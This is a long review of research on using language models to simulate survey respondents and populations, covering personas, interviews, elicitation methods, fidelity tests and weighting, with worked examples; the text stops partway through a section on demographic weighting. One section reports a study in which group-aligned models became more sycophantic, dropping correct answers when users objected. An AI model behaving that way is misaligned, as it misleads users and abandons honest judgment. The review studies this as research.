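A description of a person can range from one word to two hours of their speech. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of description on the same people in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since revised with a 2026 model. They recruited 1,052 American adults, who gave a long interview and then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), a personality questionnaire and five economic games with real money. Two weeks later, the participants repeated everything except the interview. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 answer in each person's place, giving it different information about that person each time but never the answer it had to predict.

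| Information about the person | Survey answers matched | Correlation with personality scores | Average error in games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic label | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

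The last row is a practical ceiling, since people do not always give the same answer when asked a question again. A practical floor is to predict the sample's most common answer to each question for everyone, which matches 59.3% of survey answers.

**Demographic labels** need the least data. The prompt gives a person's age, sex, race or party, and the model supplies the rest from its training. This is one of the older methods. According to *S²-MAS* (2026), Argyle and co-authors gave GPT-3 short demographic backstories and compared each simulated subgroup's answers with survey samples. In the table, simulations built from labels score only one point above the floor. Park and colleagues also ran a simulation with no information about the person. The labelled simulations agreed with that generic one 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time, so a population built this way is largely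 the model's default person with small adjustments.

Labels may still be enough for population totals, where errors about individuals can cancel out. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that uses no interviews or individual training records. The paper measures error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. On new questions from survey families in its training data, the system's distance was 4.5%, against 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics. On entirely new questions, the system's distance was 4.7%, and Claude Opus 5.5 did better, at 3.3%, with a few examples in its prompt.

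**Invented personas** add detail to the label. The best-known set is the 1,586 personas that Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built in *PERSONA* as a test bed for pluralistic alignment. They started with census microdata, the anonymised records of real Americans, and added personality scores drawn from published statistics. They took core values, quirks and mannerisms from a list they had compiled by hand. GPT-4 discarded about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent and wrote the remaining open-ended parts, such as lifestyle.

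The filter let through a persona of a one-year-old boy from Missouri who has high conscientiousness and loves to play with his food. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) reproduces this persona in full. Like every other persona in the set, it comes with 200 recorded preferences between answers to contentious questions. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) draws on a newer set built from census statistics. It leaves out everyone under 18 and treats the profiles as background, not as evidence of what a person prefers.

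The preferences in PERSONA are invented too. GPT-4 answered each of 3,868 questions without seeing the persona, then rewrote the answer to suit the persona's values, and the dataset records that the persona prefers the rewritten version. When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time. As a check, Castricato and colleagues had 80 people imitate 20 of the personas, four people to each. Agreement between their choices and GPT-4's mostly fell between a kappa of 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is evidence that people and models interpret a description similarly, but the study didn't test whether real people who fit the description would make the same choices.

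Even a true description may add little if it is short. The paragraphs that Park's participants wrote about their own background and personality did no better on the survey than a label. *S²-MAS* offers 500 million personas, with household profiles calibrated on real survey data, but the large number does not make up for missing evidence of what the households believe. *PLURAL* (2026) compared real and invented material directly by training a model towards Indian values on each. Data based on a real values survey cut the model's error by 18.1%, while the same amount of data based on invented personas cut it by 7%.

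**Generated life stories** come from a base model, meaning one that has not been tuned. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that much of the reported failure of simulation comes from asking tuned assistants, which give a narrower range of answers, to play a role. In a method Kang describes, called Anthology, the researcher gives the base model an open request such as "Tell me about yourself", and it writes a first-person life story without being told who the narrator is. The researcher then asks further questions to establish how likely the narrator is to have each demographic trait.

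Anthology next pairs the stories with the real people in a target survey. For a person $i$ with traits $t_{i1}, \dots, t_{ik}$ and a story $j$, the quality of the match is

$$w_{ij} = \prod_{l=1}^{k} P(d_{jl} = t_{il}),$$

where $d_{jl}$ is the narrator's value for trait $l$. If a narrator is a woman with probability 0.9, in her thirties with probability 0.5 and from the South with probability 0.4, her match with a Southern woman in her thirties is 0.18. The method either chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total or gives each person the best story, even if several people then share it. So the only real data it needs are the population's demographics. On questions from a Pew Research Center panel, Kang reports answers closer to the real distribution and more internally consistent than those from earlier persona methods.

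**Survey records** are the first material on this scale that contains a real person's opinions. In Park's study they raised accuracy by nine points over the label, but those records came from the same people and mostly the same survey as the test questions. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) simulated demographic groups in five target surveys, using personas that a model wrote from film reviews, shopping histories and unrelated surveys. These personas seldom did better than a label with a single attribute, such as "You are Male".

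One reason is that the model had to guess each source person's demographics and often assigned people to the wrong group. Sorting the personas by their true demographics usually improved the match. The researchers also used the General Social Survey, writing personas from 80% of each respondent's answers and predicting the other 20%. When the personas included true demographics, the average distance over three runs was 0.134, against 0.149 for the label. Without them it was 0.163, worse than the label. When the personas were written from only 40% or 60% of the answers, even those with true demographics scored about the same as the label.

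**Interviews** cost more to collect. Park's participants talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed an existing social-science protocol and made up its own follow-up questions. They received $60 for the interview and the first round of tests. The transcripts average 6,491 words and cover life history, family, work and views on society. In them, participants answer about one survey question in ten outright and give a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

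When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which kept about three-quarters of the gain over a label. A 24-minute interview might do worse, since random fragments of a long conversation cover more topics than a short conversation would. Bullet-point summaries scored 68.7%, so the model mainly uses what people said, not how they said it. *InterviewSim* (2026) avoids the cost of new interviews by using public archived ones, which limits the population to people who have already been interviewed.

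The figure that other papers tend to cite for these agents is 85%, as in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*. It comes from the earlier version of the study and expresses accuracy as a share of people's own consistency. By the same arithmetic the revised results are 76% for the label, 87% for the interview and 92% for the interview and survey together. None of the material helped with the economic games, where every simulation did about as badly as assuming that everyone makes the average choice (an error of 0.28). What people say about themselves may not reveal how they act when money is at stake. (Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations, although they collected the data before that.)

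**Training** changes the model itself instead of its prompt. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. The trained model matched 75.2% of survey answers, but only 62.2% when demographics replaced the interviews and surveys.

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to stand in for people in a group writing a consensus statement. Each member of a group of three to five people in the United Kingdom first wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted a consensus statement, each person wrote a critique of it, and the model revised the statement. A digital representative writes the critique in a person's place. The researchers trained a single model, shared across people, on 1,828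 participants and tested it on 462 others. To represent a new person, it receives that person's opinion and the draft statement, and optionally other information about them.

Jarrett and colleagues judge a representative by its effect on the outcome. A representative is a good substitute if the group values the revised statement as much as the one their own critiques would have produced, even if its critiques are worded differently from theirs. Even when trained representatives replaced a whole group, the members' predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all, while untrained representatives lowered it significantly.

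The test is not very demanding. Another model predicted the agreement, and no participant confirmed it. The system also tends to ignore unusual critiques, so one person can easily be replaced without affecting the outcome. The representative's input may also already contain much of what it has to write. One participant's critique repeated, with the words "as I said earlier", that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The larger representative made the same point, presumably because the participant's opinion was in its input.

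### Matching the set to a population

Sampling from a census gets the ages and regions right, but people of the same age and region differ in ways that a census does not record. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) had models answer a personality questionnaire as personas from several public sets. The scores differed clearly from those of real people. Their own method selects personas by how they answer.

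The researchers started from blogs, Reddit and Twitter, kept users with at least six suitable posts, and had a model summarise each user in up to 100 words with evidence from the posts. After another model removed roughly the weakest 30%, over 160,000 personas remained. Each persona answered the questionnaire, and the researchers compared the results with about a million human responses from 223 countries and regions.

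The first selection step is importance weighting. It asks how common a set of answers $x_i$ is among real people compared with how common it is among the personas:

$$w_i = \frac{\hat r_{\text{human}}(x_i)}{\hat r_{\text{persona}}(x_i)}.$$

A weight above 1 means that the pool has too few personas of that kind. Hu and colleagues rank all personas by weight and keep the top 70%. Here is a small invented example with 100 personas and one trait, how outgoing a person is:

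| Outgoing | Real people | Personas | Weight | Personas kept | Share after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 10 | 3.0 | 10 | 14% |
| Middle | 40% | 30 | 1.33 | 30 | 43% |
| High | 30% | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | 43% |

The cut reduces the total variation distance from 0.30 to 0.16, but the set still has half as many reserved personas as it should. Standard importance sampling would draw each persona with probability proportional to its weight. Some reserved personas would then be repeated, and the shares would match the target 30%, 40% and 30% on average. Hu and colleagues use the weights only to rank personas, which removes surplus personas but doesn't make up for missing ones.

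The second step uses optimal transport, the mathematics of rearranging one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Think of each persona as a heap of sand and each real person as a hole of the same size. The cost of moving sand from a heap to a hole is the squared difference between their answers, and the method looks for the cheapest way to fill every hole. (In practice it adds a term that spreads each heap over several holes, which makes the problem easier to compute.) If $\bar c_i$ is the average cost of moving persona $i$'s sand, the method draws personas for the final set with probability

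$$\pi_i \propto e^{-\bar c_i/\tau},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ penalises distant personas more heavily. Suppose three personas score 2, 3 and 5 on a trait, and three real people score 2, 3 and 3. The cheapest plan sends 2 to 2, 3 to 3 and 5 to 3, at costs of 0, 0 and 4. With $\tau = 2$, the draw picks the first two personas 47% of the time each and the third only 6% of the time. The result is nearer to the real people than an equal mix, but it is not an exact match, because two-thirds of them scored 3.

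The selection helped mainly on the personality questionnaire it used, where the selected personas' average error was 29% lower than that of a random set of the same size from the same pool. On three other psychological questionnaires, their error was 5% lower than the random set's. The selected set still beat the best public set by 33% on those three, so most of that advantage came from the social-media material.

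To simulate a particular group, Hu and colleagues retrieve the closest personas and have a model rewrite them to fit. For example, a young woman in Canada who likes yoga became Alex, a 16-year-old Californian on her school's track team. On a survey of American teenagers' health behaviour, the method reduced one measure of error by 34% compared with the original pool. On the World Values Survey, the test closest to pluralistic alignment, the same measure fell by only 2% in East Asia, 5% in North America and 7% in Western Europe. A population can evidently have realistic personalities without having realistic values. The method also cannot select people missing from the pool, which contains only people who post online in English.

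### Reading off an answer

The most direct way to poll a simulated population is to have each persona pick one option and count the picks. The model can instead give a probability for each option, such as 60% yes and 40% no, for each persona, and these are then averaged. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose each of 30 similar personas is 60% likely to say yes. If the model always outputs the more likely answer, the count is 100% yes, while the average of the probabilities is 60%. If the model samples each answer according to these probabilities, the count will be about 60%, with a typical error of nine percentage points.

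Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared these ways of expressing a distribution. They asked five models for the answers of groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a given country. The questions came from American and international opinion surveys and from a new survey about which books people would read. A model could state percentages, write out a sequence of 30 sampled answers, or have its answer shares read from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters. The scores are total variation distances from the real groups, so lower is better:

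| Method | GPT-4 | Claude Opus (2024) | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.226 | 0.244 |
| Thirty sampled answers | 0.278 | 0.325 | 0.328 |
| Probabilities of the answer letters | 0.550 | – | 0.495 |

Giving every option an equal share scores 0.363, so the letter probabilities did worse than a guess made with no knowledge. Meister and colleagues showed why with a simpler experiment, in which they told a model the exact bias of a coin and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's probabilities for heads and tails were far from that bias, although it could state the bias correctly and write a sequence of flips in roughly the right proportions. The paper calls the difference between stating a distribution and sampling from it the knowledge-to-simulation gap. This gap accounted for 9% to 44% of the error. Some of it is unavoidable, since even 30 draws from the true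 distribution would score 0.115.

Older work also relied on such probabilities, including Sorensen and colleagues' comparison of tuned and untuned models and the distributional mode of Modular Pluralism. Part of the overconfidence that work found might disappear if the model were asked for percentages instead. Showing the model real answer distributions for five similar questions also helped. But stated percentages are only a good guess. On the American surveys and the book questions, GPT-4 scored 0.204 and human guessers 0.250, and people are known to be poor judges of what their political opponents think.

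A model can state what Democrats think without simulating any individual Democrat. Lee and colleagues combine this approach with simulated individuals by asking each persona to give a percentage for each answer option, then averaging the results. In a pilot study on American opinion questions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, this consistently did better than having each persona pick one answer and counting the picks. The picks tended to concentrate on one option, and many options that real people chose got none.

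The improvement from adding personas levelled off near 30 per group, but the pilot tried only 30, 50 and 100, so a smaller set might have done as well. The pilot's personas were also each built from a single attribute, which made them so similar that a hundred would add little to thirty. Adding personas may keep helping for longer when they are more varied. In Hu's tests, where each persona gave its own answers to the questionnaire, the match was still improving slightly between 5,000 and 10,000 personas.

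Stated percentages also have drawbacks. A real person usually gives one answer, so "60% yes" from a single persona expresses the model's uncertainty about that person. Percentages for separate questions don't show which opinions go together in the same person. Finding out whether the residents who oppose car-free streets also oppose higher parking fees requires simulated people who each give one answer to each question.

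### Simulated people who deliberate

The simulated people described so far answer alone. In *Plurals*, a software library by Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2024), they can read and respond to each other. Its "agents" are language models with personas, which a user can write or draw from the American National Election Studies, a survey of voters. To draw a persona from the survey, the program samples a respondent and puts that person's demographics and political positions into the prompt. A "structure" sets which agents see which contributions. Agents may work separately, speak in sequence, debate or form any other network. Another language model, the "moderator", can summarise the discussion at the end.

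Users also choose how agents should treat what they read. Some ready-made instructions follow an older theory of deliberation, which values rational argument and consensus. Others follow a later theory, which also values emotion and personal stories and accepts that people may still disagree at the end. In one example, a chief executive collects comments from simulated employees on a draft policy on working from home, and gives more weight to the employees it would affect most.

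Once agents have influenced each other, their answers no longer estimate what the population thinks now. At best they estimate what it might think after a discussion. The moderator can also drop a minority's point, just as the summariser in Modular Pluralism dropped values from the comments it read. Plurals is better suited to improving a text than to measuring opinion, and its main tests were of that use. In three randomised experiments, simulated focus groups helped to write material for a particular audience, such as liberals or conservatives. Real members of that audience preferred the result to a model's unaided attempt in 75% of trials. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test whether the simulated discussions resembled discussions among real members, and they say that the system should not replace human deliberation.

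## How closely simulated groups match real ones

Researchers have four kinds of test for simulated groups, and a system that passes one often fails another. Suppose Paris simulated a thousand residents to learn what people think of car-free streets and parking fees. The answer frequencies would be right if the same share of simulated and real residents supported each measure. The variation would be right if simulated drivers disagreed among themselves as much as real drivers do. The links between answers would be right if simulated residents who opposed car-free streets also opposed higher fees as often as real ones do. Finally, if the city trained a model to answer like its residents, the training should not change the model's other behavior, such as how easily it gives up a correct answer when a user objects.

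### Answer frequencies

The broadest test of frequencies comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*. It combines 20 datasets, from opinion surveys to gambles and moral dilemmas, with participants from more than 130 countries. A model reads a description of a group and predicts what share of it chose each answer. If $P$ is the real distribution, $Q$ the prediction and $U$ an equal share for every option, the score is based on total variation distance (TVD):

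$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right).$$

A perfect prediction scores 100 and equal shares score 0. For a population that splits 80 to 20, equal shares are off by 0.30. A prediction of 70/30 is off by 0.10 and scores 67, while 20/80 is off by 0.60 and scores −100. (In practice the denominator is an average over the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when real people split evenly.)

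Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the 45 models tested, scored 40.8 on average, so its errors were about 60% as large as those from guessing that every answer had an equal share. Most models scored below 20, and ten below zero. Claude's score varied widely by dataset, from 67 on American opinion questions to 20 on Latin American ones, 6 on choices between gambles and −9 on a questionnaire about Machiavellian attitudes, which companies tune their models not to express.

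Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. They sorted the questions by the entropy of the human answers, scaled so that 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means the answers are evenly spread. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and became a loss above an entropy of about 0.8. On a yes-or-no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of roughly 76 to 24, so the loss begins at ordinary levels of disagreement. The researchers read the base models' answers from letter probabilities but asked the tuned models for percentages, so the comparison partly reflects this difference in method. But asking for percentages is the better method for tuned models, and they still did worse than the base models on the contested questions.

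Predictions also got worse when the prompt specified a group within the population. On the same questions, scores fell by 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, 5.0 for political affiliation and 9.9 for religious practice. The researchers chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the typical drop is probably smaller.

All 45 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the score of 40.8 probably understates what current models can do. Scores rose with model size and, across eight models, correlated at 0.94 with scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning, but giving Claude extra time to reason lowered its score slightly. Claude Opus 5.5 made only small errors in the European study described earlier, but that study used different questions and included examples in the prompt. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra and other recent models on questions from six of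 SimBench's survey datasets, but it measures accuracy as an equivalent number of real respondents, so it doesn't provide an updated SimBench score.

A model can match how often a group gives each answer without correctly predicting what each member will say. Suppose 60 of 100 residents support a measure. A model that predicts support from everyone is right about 60 of them, but overstates support by 40 percentage points. A model that assigns 60 yeses and 40 noes at random gets the shares right, but is right about only 52 people on average. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models that stated a distribution came within a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.011 to 0.023 of the human answers on the General Social Survey, equivalent to a Jensen–Shannon distance of about 0.10 to 0.15. The models did worse than simple statistical methods at predicting individuals.

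Giving a model more information about each person does not always improve both its accuracy about individuals and its match to the population. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, gave models more and more facts about each respondent. In 26% of the steps they tabulated, one measure improved while the other got worse. On an immigration question, one batch of extra facts made Qwen3 235B more accurate about individuals but raised the share it predicted would answer "quite good" from 35% to 44%, further from the real share of 31%.

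Simulating more people doesn't solve the problem. In the same experiments, the match stopped improving at around 50 to 100 simulated people, with a clear error remaining. A sample of real people keeps getting closer to the population as it grows because its errors are random, but simulated people share the model's biases, which remain however many people are simulated.

### Variation inside a group

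A simulation can match the whole population and still be wrong about how much people within each group differ. Suppose a city has equal numbers of younger and older residents, and 60% of the younger and 40% of the older support a measure. Overall support is 50%. It is also 50% in a simulation where every younger resident says yes and every older one says no. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance of the answers has two parts,

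$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid g)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid g]\big),$$

the average variance within groups and the variance between the groups' averages. The total is 0.25 in both cases. In the real city, 0.24 of it lies within the age groups. In the simulation, none of it does.

This error is called flattening. Dahiya reports in *Mind the Gaps* (2026) that Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson identified it in 2025, along with a second error called misportrayal. A model misportrays a group when it answers with what outsiders think of the group's members instead of what the members say about themselves. Dahiya reports that this affects marginalised groups most. A model playing a blind person, for instance, might dwell on hardship because sighted writers do. A survey of members would show that the model is wrong, but to detect misportrayal,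 researchers also need outsiders' guesses about the members, so they can see whether the model is closer to those guesses or to the members' own answers.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests how a prompt can cause such errors. A label such as "Hispanic man" may steer the model towards text about ethnicity as well as text by Hispanic men. Tuning may add to the problem if it rewards the model for guessing what the typical member of a group would like to read.

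Flattening is easier to measure. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compares simulated answers to 22 survey questions with real ones. The simulation ranked the questions by their average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71, but the average variance of its answers was 0.06, against 0.10 among real people. Two versions trained on earlier survey data recovered most of the missing variance, reaching 0.09, but their full answer distributions still differed significantly from the human ones on at least 21 of the 22 questions, compared with 20 for the version without this training.

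Too little variation also distorts simulated experiments. Researchers often report an effect as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within them, and conventionally call a $d$ of 0.8 large. With a variance of 0.06 instead of 0.10, the same difference in averages gives a $d$ 29% larger. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents Chiron, a model trained to avoid this. Published experiments usually give averages and standard deviations but not individual answers, so the team generated artificial respondents whose answers fit the published figures and trained Chiron on those. On 25 effects from studies outside the training data, Chiron's average error in $d$ was 0.22, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for leading general models.

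Dahiya's remedy, a "mixture of minds", gives different kinds of people different models. It resembles a much larger Modular Pluralism, except that its communities are based on similarities in writing instead of political labels. The system, Anacreon, starts with individuals who have published a lot of text. A separate model learns to place samples by the same author close together and samples by different authors far apart. Anacreon then assigns every other text to the nearest starting individual and trains a small add-on to Gemma 4 12B on each cluster. Dahiya trained 420 add-ons and kept 400. Before answering a question, each resulting model writes a short account of the emotions the question provokes.

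Dahiya, who works for the company Semilattice, tested Anacreon on a population of small merchants who take card payments in person, modelled for one customer. The main score is 1 minus the average gap between predicted and real answers, with the gap measured as a fraction of the answer scale's length, so perfect predictions score 1. The median cluster scored 0.775. The least accurate clusters had much the same mix of ages, incomes and locations as the whole population, so the errors do not seem to be concentrated in one demographic group.

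It is less clear that this solves flattening, because flattened predictions can score higher on this measure. Suppose equal numbers of people answer a five-point question with 2, 3 and 4. A model that predicts 3 for everyone scores 0.83, while a model that reproduces the real spread but assigns the answers to people at random scores 0.78. Dahiya acknowledges that a model can score well while losing the population's variance. The test questions are a further weakness, because nobody asked the merchants to answer them. Another model extracted both the questions and the answers from the same kind of public text used for training.

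### Links between answers

If half of residents oppose car-free streets and half oppose higher parking fees, the share who oppose both could be anything from 0% to 50%. A politician would need to know that share to tell whether the same people oppose both measures or two separate groups do.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested such links with 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political and religious attitudes. They compared two ways of making the small model Phi-3 Mini answer as ten groups, including Germans, women, liberals and older people. One was to put a persona in the prompt. The other was OpinionGPT, which adds a component for each group, trained separately on Reddit forums where members of that group answer questions. Each version answered each question 500 times.

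OpinionGPT matched the answer frequencies on single questions better than the persona did for eight of the ten groups. Its answers often varied more than real people's, whereas the persona reduced variation and sometimes produced the same answer almost every time.

For the links, the researchers calculated each group's average answer to each question on an ordered scale. They then measured, for every pair of questions, whether groups with a high average on one also had a high average on the other. Finally they correlated the resulting pattern with the pattern among real people:

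| | Correlation with human pattern, single questions | Correlation with human pattern, 12 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Human averages shuffled at random | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

OpinionGPT matched the frequencies of answers better than the persona method but reproduced the links between them less well, and neither method came close to the human pattern. The persona method's advantage was also small. On single questions, OpinionGPT's correlations were slightly closer to the human values in size, though less similar in pattern. The persona method's pattern is probably better because, as Williams and colleagues suggest, one model plays all ten groups, while OpinionGPT's separately trained components can diverge.

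This test can show whether groups that value family more also respect authority more, but not whether the same people do both. The model answered each question separately, so it produced no simulated individuals with full sets of answers to compare. The results also come from one small model and only ten groups, some of which overlap.

Studies of simulated individuals also find distorted relationships between variables, though these are not always too weak. Anthis and colleagues cite work in which personality traits were much more strongly correlated in language models than in people, as if each simulated person were too consistent. Dahiya describes research on "digital twins", simulations of specific survey respondents, in which a large share of the statistical relationships among the twins differed in size or direction from those among the real people. A researcher who used such a population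 to find out which residents oppose a policy, and why, could get the wrong answer even if the simulation estimated overall support correctly.

### Changes elsewhere in the model's behaviour

Training a model to represent a group can change more than its opinions. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or honest judgment. They had a model turn each of 1,330 Pew survey questions into a chat message and write replies that each argued for one of the survey answers. For each group, they treated the replies that argued for its most common answer as the preferred ones.

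The researchers used this material to align four small models to 13 American groups: Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and three groups each by education, income and marital status. They compared a one-line persona in the prompt, ordinary training on the preferred replies, and direct preference optimisation on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Direct preference optimisation worked best, raising the average share of new questions on which a model favoured its group's most common answer from 40% to 47%. The persona raised it only to 41%. The gains were uneven. After the same amount of training, the share rose from 40% to 53% for Democrats and from 35% to 42% for Republicans.

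Zhao and colleagues then gave the models prompts that did not mention any group. Some were Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged that they were. Another model rated how warmly each reply validated the poster, how far it accepted the poster's account and how much it hedged. The other prompts were factual questions, for which the researchers measured how much accuracy fell when the user suggested a wrong answer, and how often a model dropped a correct answer after the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

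When the models were trained by direct preference optimisation, three of the seven measures varied with the target group by more than chance: validation and both measures of giving in to a challenge. Models aligned to Democrats averaged 2.9 out of 5 on validation, and models aligned to Republicans averaged 2.7. The Democrat-aligned models gave up a correct answer on 10% of factual questions, and the Republican-aligned models did so on 13%. These differences are modest, but the factual questions had nothing to do with politics. The changes also ran in different directions, so a single average across the measures would have hidden at least half of them.

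Validation is the hardest of these results to interpret, because a warmer reply may reflect a changed opinion rather than more flattery. One post came from a man who had left work for five hours when his grandmother was in hospital. A Democrat-aligned model excused him and criticised the employer, while its Republican-aligned counterpart stressed workplace policies. The most similar training question asked whether people had cut their working hours to balance work and family, and the two groups' most common answers were opposite. Zhao and colleagues accept that the models may have applied their group's view to a new case. That would be a success for steerable pluralism if the user had asked for that group's view, but the user had not.

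The training method mattered more than the group for some behaviours. Ordinary training on the preferred replies made every model hedge less, by more than a point out of five, as expected, because the researchers had asked for replies that argued one side without hedging. Direct preference optimisation changed hedging much less, probably because the rejected replies were as blunt as the preferred ones. The researchers trained each version only once and used models with at most eight billion parameters, so the differences between particular groups are less certain than the finding that such side effects occur.

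### The case for imperfect simulations

Anthis and colleagues defend simulation as a research method while accepting most of these criticisms. They describe five problems: too little diversity, bias about particular groups, sycophancy, humanlike answers produced by processes unlike human thinking, and poor performance in new situations. They think all five can be addressed and that most studies have tried only a few of the available remedies.

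Their strongest evidence is a 2024 study by Hewitt and co-authors of 70 American survey experiments. GPT-4 predicted which treatments would have larger effects, with a correlation of 91% after adjusting for measurement error, compared with 84% for members of the public. Experts did about as well as GPT-4 where their forecasts were available. A model can rank effects correctly while exaggerating all of them, so this result is consistent with the large errors that Ye and colleagues found. Anthis and colleagues point out that the study did not separate out the results people found hard to predict, where researchers would learn most from a simulation.

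Several of the proposed remedies have since worked at least partly. Interviews made simulations of individuals more accurate than demographic labels did, having models state percentages made answer frequencies more accurate, and Chiron's training restored much of the missing variation. The evidence on whether simulations reproduce the links between answers is less encouraging, although the World Values Survey test used an old and very small model.

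Anthis and colleagues consider only two narrow uses of simulation justified so far. Researchers can use it in pilot studies, to choose their methods before recruiting people, and in exploratory work such as looking for hypotheses, where missing a good idea can do more harm than following up a bad one. They would wait for better methods before using it for replications or for complete studies without human participants. They also asked researchers to register simulated predictions publicly before collecting human data, as the study of 22 survey questions later did. That study's results fit their position quite well, because the simulation was useful for anticipating which questions would get high or low average answers but not for replacing the survey.

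This defence does not cover an assistant that consults simulated people before it answers the public. Researchers who simulate a pilot study later collect real answers and can discover that the simulation was wrong. A user who asks an assistant how religious people see organ donation gets the simulated view directly, and the models in SimBench lost the most accuracy on religious practice. Hu and colleagues advise against relying on simulations where errors could cause harm, and warn that replacing participants could deprive marginalised communities of a say in decisions that affect them.

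## How the groups' answers are weighted and combined

Even if every simulated group answered exactly as its real members do, a developer would still have to decide how much each group's answer should count. Nearly all the systems described so far use a weighted average. If $P_k(y \mid x)$ is the probability that component $k$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, the output is

$$P_M(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\, P_k(y \mid x), \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k = 1.$$

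Statisticians call a weighted average of the groups' answer distributions a mixture. Its components can be community models, demographic groups or single simulated people. Modular Pluralism and most simulated polls weight the components equally.

### When a weight is a share of the population

Any weights that add up to one produce a valid set of answer shares, so nobody can tell from the output whether the weights mean anything. According to Wu and Bodhwani, a mixture estimates what a population thinks only if the groups do not overlap, together include everyone, and are each weighted by their share of that population.

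When groups overlap, people who belong to more of them get extra influence. Suppose a city is half women and half men, and 30% of each are over sixty. A developer combines a model of women, a model of men and a model of people over sixty, weighted 50:50:30 to match the groups' sizes. Residents over sixty are counted twice, once by sex and once by age, so they get 60/130, or 46%, of the total weight, although they are 30% of the population.

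A missing group is harder to notice. When a developer rescales the remaining weights to add up to one, the missing people are counted as if they agreed with the average of everyone else. Suppose 90% of residents belong to groups whose average support for a measure is 60%, and the missing 10% all oppose it. The mixture gives 60% support, but the true figure is 54%.

The right weights can also depend on the question. If people over sixty are 30% of a city's adults but 45% of those who vote in a local referendum, a model of the city's opinion should give their answers 30% of the weight, and a model of the referendum result should give them 45%.

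Equal weights have a problem of their own, because a group's influence then depends on how many components represent it. Take three modules that support a policy with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5. Now split the first module into two identical ones, perhaps because a developer decides that urban and suburban progressives are separate communities. The average becomes

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1}{4} = 0.6,$$

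although nobody has changed their mind. With population weights the two new modules would share the old module's third, a sixth each, and the result would stay at 0.5.

Even with correct weights, a model's predictions for individual groups can be wrong. In the case from Wu and Bodhwani described earlier, two groups of equal size support an option at 0.8 and 0.2, but the model predicts 0.2 and 0.8. Real and predicted overall support are both 0.5, but they match only because the groups are equal in size. In a district where the first group makes up 70% of residents, real support is $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$, while the model predicts 0.38.

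### Groups built from public statistics

*Demographic Pluralism* tries to meet the conditions on the weights by building its groups from population statistics, without needing survey answers. One of its worked examples is a question to Belgians about whether Germany has too much, too little or about the right amount of influence in the European Union.

The first step is to choose attributes. The method always uses age and gender, and a language model decides which of education, religion and ethnicity matter for the question. For the Belgian question, the model chose education and religion. Age has only two bands, 15 to 64 and 65 or over.

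Next the method forms every combination of the attributes and multiplies their shares:

$$\bar w_i = \prod_{k} P(A_k = a_{ik}).$$

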